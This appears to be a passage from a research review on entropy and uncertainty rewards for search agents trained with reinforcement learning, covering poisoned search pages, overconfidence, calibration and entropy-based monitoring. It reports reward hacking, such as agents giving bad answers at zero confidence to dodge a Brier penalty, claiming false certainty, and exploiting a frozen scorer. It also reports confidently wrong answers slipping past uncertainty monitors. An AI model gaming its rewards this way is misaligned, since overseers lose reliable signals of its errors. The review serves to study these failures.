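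| | Before searching | After the false page | After the true page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the right city | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Belief in the wrong city | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Belief in the third city | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

As with the refuted favourite earlier, the more useful search is the one that raises entropy. The main kinds of reward would pay these amounts:

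| Reward | Search that found the false page | Search that found the true page |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | +0.66 | −0.46 |
| EMPG's clarity bonus, weight 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| TEPO's dense reward, final answer right | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| TEPO's dense reward, final answer wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in log-belief in the right city | −2.08 | +2.30 |
| The same gain, clipped at zero | 0 | +2.30 |
| Size of the change in belief | 0.56 | 0.84 |

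(The EMPG and TEPO rows assume that the entropy of the agent's text matches the entropy of its answer. They also use α = 0.5 for TEPO and leave out EMPG's rescaling.)

Under a reward for falling entropy, the agent earns 0.66 if it answers right after reading the false page, but only 0.20 in total if it keeps searching. TEPO gives no reward for the wrong answer because it multiplies all rewards by the answer's score. But if the agent goes on to answer correctly, the search that misled it still earns more than the search that corrected it.

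The log-belief reward gets both signs right. However, it penalizes the first query for the page it happened to return, even though the query may have been sensible. Averaging over many attempts corrects this if similar queries usually find accurate pages.

The last row is the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the search. *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026) notes that the expected fall in entropy equals the expected KL divergence. The divergence is never negative, so a reward based on it would be positive for the correction, and it needs no reference answer. But the agent would also earn this reward when it was misled, and could keep earning it by repeatedly changing its mind.

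### Misleading search results

Hu and colleagues discuss "poisoned" search results only as something that confuses the model and raises its entropy. But a skilfully written false page makes the model more certain and lowers its entropy, so a reward for reducing entropy would teach the agent to look for more pages like it.

Hu and colleagues tested their agent on WebDetective, a benchmark of long searches that includes a "lead-astray" score, where lower is better. They did not plant false pages. Their 3-billion-parameter agent scored 0.337 and answered 30.0% of questions correctly, compared with 0.364 and 26.5% for Search-R1. This is a small improvement. The two agents scored 0.89 and 0.88 for gathering sufficient evidence, so most of their failures seem to come from how they used the evidence, which a reward for better searches may not fix.

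Oh and colleagues argue that only actions that bring in outside information should lower an agent's total uncertainty. They also require such an action to be "evidential", meaning that it is factual or does not conflict with what the agent has stored. In the example, the false page would pass the second test because it arrives first and conflicts with nothing, and the true page would then fail because it conflicts with the false one. Oh and colleagues assume that observations are reliable, and they acknowledge that their proposal may not work when observations are unreliable or adversarial. They suggest that an agent would then need to model how much it trusts each source.

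### Overconfidence after searching

Search may make agents overconfident even without a reward for certainty. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence in its answers under three conditions: without tools, with tools but no extra training, and after reinforcement learning with tools. They compared its average confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three:

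| Benchmark and tool | No tools | Tools, untrained | Tools, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA, search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024, Python | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| MATH-500, Python | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and training increased the effect. With a Python interpreter, confidence in wrong answers fell, though it remained far too high. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search engine nearly always returns something, so the agent may treat having searched as a sign that its answer is right. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly.

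The reward in *IG-Search* could cancel part of such an effect. It compares the log-probability of the right answer given the real search results with the average log-probability given results from other questions in the batch. If reading any document changes the model's confidence, that change appears on both sides of the comparison.

### Beliefs that drift from the truth

An early mistake can also spoil an agent's later searches. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, measure an agent's distance from the truth as

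Ψ = −log b(s*)

where b(s*) is its belief in the true state of the task. In the band example, the false page lowers entropy from 1.05 to 0.39 but raises Ψ from 0.92 to 3.00.

One analysis assumes that an agent makes larger errors in updating its beliefs the further those beliefs are from the truth. Under this assumption, beyond some distance, further questions no longer bring the agent closer to the truth on average. The analysis calls this the belief-trap region. An agent there can be very certain, since assigning a probability of 0.99 to a wrong answer leaves almost no entropy in its beliefs.

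Zou and colleagues also argue that a long, useless tail after the trap reduces the credit that training gives to good early questions, and can turn it negative. Their measurements under PPO support the reduction. But their condition for negative credit looks too strict to be met, because it requires the agent's expected success to fall during the tail by more than the number of good steps before the trap. If success earns 1, expected success can fall by at most 1.

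The T³ method cuts an attempt short when the agent seems to have entered the trap. In a number-guessing game, it stops the attempt when the agent makes a guess that earlier clues have ruled out. In a puzzle with yes-or-no questions, it stops after five "unknown" replies in a row. When the agent has to infer a user's taste in films, it stops if the agent's estimate moves away from the user's true taste twice in a row.

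With a 7-billion-parameter model, T³ raised success in the number game from 61.3% to 91.4% under GRPO. Under GSPO, a variant of GRPO, it raised the film recommendation score from 14.7% to 55.7%. Several other gains were below one point. In a task of identifying hidden circuits, T³ raised accuracy under PPO from 61.7% to 77.8%. Ending attempts at random, with a 10% chance at each step, also raised accuracy, to 69.0%, so part of the benefit in that task seems to come from shorter attempts.

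Each of these stopping rules relies on the logic of the game, another model's replies or the known answer, rather than on the agent's confidence, so they are suited to catching an agent that is certain and wrong. But T³ works only during training, so it cannot stop a deployed agent from drifting.

### Calibration before and after training

A calibrated agent is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. Miscalibration is usually measured by expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. If an agent is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, the error is 0.30.

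Ordinary outcome rewards can already damage calibration. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one never penalises a guess, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that training with this reward made calibration worse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own answers higher probabilities, while the gap in probability between right and wrong answers narrowed. Models trained on outcomes also attempt far more questions they would previously have declined, according to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025).

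Calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises, though. If confidence stays at 0.95 while accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the error falls from 0.65 to 0.50, even though the agent is no better at recognising its mistakes. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) therefore also reports a version of the error that includes only groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

The evidence on certainty rewards is thinner. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which introduced RENT, justifies its reward by showing that accuracy and confidence are highly correlated. But the memory experiments showed that a correlation can disappear once training rewards one of the two variables. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), certainty rewards are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of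 probability and its confidence tracks correctness on the questions at hand.

There seem to be no published figures comparing a tool-using agent's calibration after training with an outcome reward alone and after the same training with an uncertainty reward added. We therefore can't use the loss of calibration under outcome rewards to measure the harm from uncertainty rewards. The closest measurements are the earlier ones from models without tools, and they conflict. Training with self-certainty left confidence informative in mathematics but made it less informative on code. If we treat agreement between attempts as confidence, the full collapses under majority voting come close to the largest possible calibration error.

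### Rewarding honest confidence

Some groups reward calibration itself. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a penalty called the Brier score. If an answer is right with probability p and the agent states a confidence of q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q = p, so the agent does best by stating its true chance of being right. Xuan and colleagues tried this penalty on search agents. They also tried a reward of their own, which gives every right answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter agent had these results:

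| Training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 |
| Brier penalty, weight 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 |

(AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.)

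With the full penalty, the agent became very well calibrated but half as accurate. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so the agent could avoid penalties by giving bad answers and reporting zero confidence in them. Calibration rewards can therefore be exploited too. The last two designs avoid this, but an error of 0.30 is still large.

A reward that combines entropy with correctness need not improve calibration. *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds α·exp(−H) to the reward for a right answer and subtracts β·exp(−H) for a wrong one, where H measures the model's entropy. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected bonus is

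(αp − β(1 − p)) · exp(−H)

With α = β, the agent earns the most reward by being completely certain whenever p is above one half and as uncertain as possible whenever p is below it. The reward penalises confident mistakes, but an agent that is right 60% of the time has no reason to express 60% confidence.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instead uses entropy as a target for the uncertainty the model reports. Calibration error on factual questions fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for training with a Brier reward. On school mathematics, which was not part of the training, it fell from 32.2% to 3.2%. Entropy stays useful as a measurement because training doesn't reward the model for lowering it.

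### Entropy as a warning sign

A program or a person can use an agent's high uncertainty as a signal to step in. Oh and colleagues describe a clinical agent that works alone while its uncertainty is low and calls in a doctor when that uncertainty has built up. This arrangement fails when the agent is confidently wrong because, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) warns, its answer passes the filter meant to catch it.

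Rewarding low entropy can make high entropy a less reliable warning of error in two ways. If training lowers entropy for right and wrong answers alike, the old threshold stops working, but developers can set a new one. If right and wrong answers also become harder to tell apart, a new threshold won't fix the problem. In their comparison, Xuan and colleagues softened the outcome-trained agent's confidence with a fixed mathematical adjustment. Its calibration error fell only from 0.528 to 0.500, and its AUROC stayed at 0.600 because the adjustment did not change how the answers ranked by confidence.

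TEPO's useless calls lowered entropy more after training, and splitting Li and colleagues' data by benchmark shows both problems. On WebWalker, a test of navigating websites, the average useless call raised entropy by 16.3 thousandths before training with the sparse reward and lowered it by 0.7 thousandths afterwards. An alarm triggered by rising entropy would therefore tend to miss more of these calls. Useful calls lowered entropy by 53.1 thousandths, so a new threshold could still separate the two averages. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, useless calls lowered entropy by 65.2 thousandths and useful ones by 71.9, a gap of only 6.7 in which to place a threshold.

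Even rewarding an agent for believing the right answer may reduce its policy entropy. During training, InfoReasoner's entropy rose above Search-R1's, then fell sharply and settled lower. The lower entropy may be harmless if the agent has become more accurate, but a monitor set up before training would need new thresholds.

High entropy is not always a sign of trouble either. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) recommends treating entropy as telemetry rather than a quality score, because a rise can come from an ambiguous task as well as from an agent that has failed to organise its evidence. Entropy shows where the agent's behaviour changed, but a person still has to find out why.

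### Uncertainty that no action can remove

Some uncertainty remains however much an agent finds out. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the uncertainty about the next observation O, given the history h, into two parts:

H(O | h) = average of H(O | z, h) + I(O; Z | h)

An agent's uncertainty about an observation has two parts. The first, aleatoric uncertainty, is what would remain if the agent knew the state of the world, z. The second is the information the agent would gain about z from the observation. Static on a screen has a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, but the agent would learn almost nothing about z from it, while it would learn a lot from an unexplored room.

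A reward for low entropy does not distinguish between an agent that has learned something and one that only claims more confidence. Suppose an agent has to predict a match that one team has a 60% chance of winning. A forecast of 60% has an entropy of 0.67 nats. If the agent claims 99% instead, the entropy falls to 0.06, although the agent has learned nothing. An outcome reward for naming the winner does not discourage this, because the agent names the same team either way. A Brier penalty does, because its expected value rises from 0.24 to 0.39.

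Oh and colleagues point out that an agent's entropy over actions can be high either because it does not know what to do or because several actions would work. In the second case, rewarding low entropy makes the agent's actions less varied without adding to what it knows.

Rewarding information gain has the opposite weakness, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls "camping on a toy". Seeing which face of a fair die came up gives log 6, or 1.79 nats, of information, so an agent could earn the reward forever by throwing the die. If the program also subtracted the uncertainty that each throw creates, the gain and the subtraction would cancel, just as unclipped gains do over a whole attempt. An agent working on a question with a fixed answer has no such source of new uncertainty, but one that monitors prices or news might.

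### The dark room

An agent can also avoid uncertainty by staying where nothing unexpected happens. Critics raised this problem in neuroscience against the theory that brains act to minimise surprise, asking why animals don't just find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Karl Friston, the theory's best-known proponent, replied that surprise depends on what an animal expects, so an animal that expects food, light and company would find a dark room very surprising. Defenders add that an animal can avoid surprise in the long run only by first learning about its surroundings, which gives it a reason to explore.

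The first reply relies mostly on the animal's built-in expectations. In a language-model agent, the task reward has to serve the same purpose, and it is not always strong enough. Under GRPO's standard normalisation, Wang's household agents settled into predictable failure, even though completing a task earned a far larger reward than predictable observations did.

The second reply is to reward a fall in uncertainty rather than low uncertainty. An agent in a dark room then stops receiving reward once it has nothing left to learn, whereas EMPG's bonus would continue to reward it. If gains are clipped, measurement error would still give the agent a little reward.

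Agents may stick to familiar behaviour even without a reward for predictability. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on example searches for household objects, then moved the objects. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned during training, and more than half of its failures came from these searches. A bonus for confident next steps would probably strengthen this habit. Their method instead keeps explicit probabilities for the object's location and chooses the check with the highest expected information gain.

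### How far the safeguards help

Correctness gating, as in TEPO, is a good defence against rewarding confident wrong answers. It is weaker inside a successful attempt, where it cannot distinguish the false page from the true one. It also doesn't stop false certainty from being rewarded when a forecast happens to come true.

A small weight on falling entropy helps as long as the outcome still depends on what the agent does. In the band example, suppose a right answer earns 1 and the agent always names its favourite city. Continuing to search then earns more than stopping at the false page unless the weight exceeds about 2.2. But if the true page had left the agent slightly favouring the wrong city, both choices would lead to a wrong answer, and stopping early would earn more at any positive weight. When every attempt in a group fails like this, GRPO's division also cancels out the weight,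 however small it is. With belief rewards, the limit can be much lower, since Auzina and colleagues' training collapsed at a weight of 0.5.

Scoring with a frozen copy of the model stops an agent from raising its reward by changing its own probabilities, but a page that states a falsehood clearly will probably mislead the copy too. A reward for low entropy will then favour that page every time. A reward for belief in the right answer will penalise it, but that protection comes mainly from already knowing the answer. A frozen copy is useful for monitoring because its scores for a given text do not drift during training. The same copy should not also supply a reward for certainty, since Intuitor's model learned to exploit a frozen scorer.
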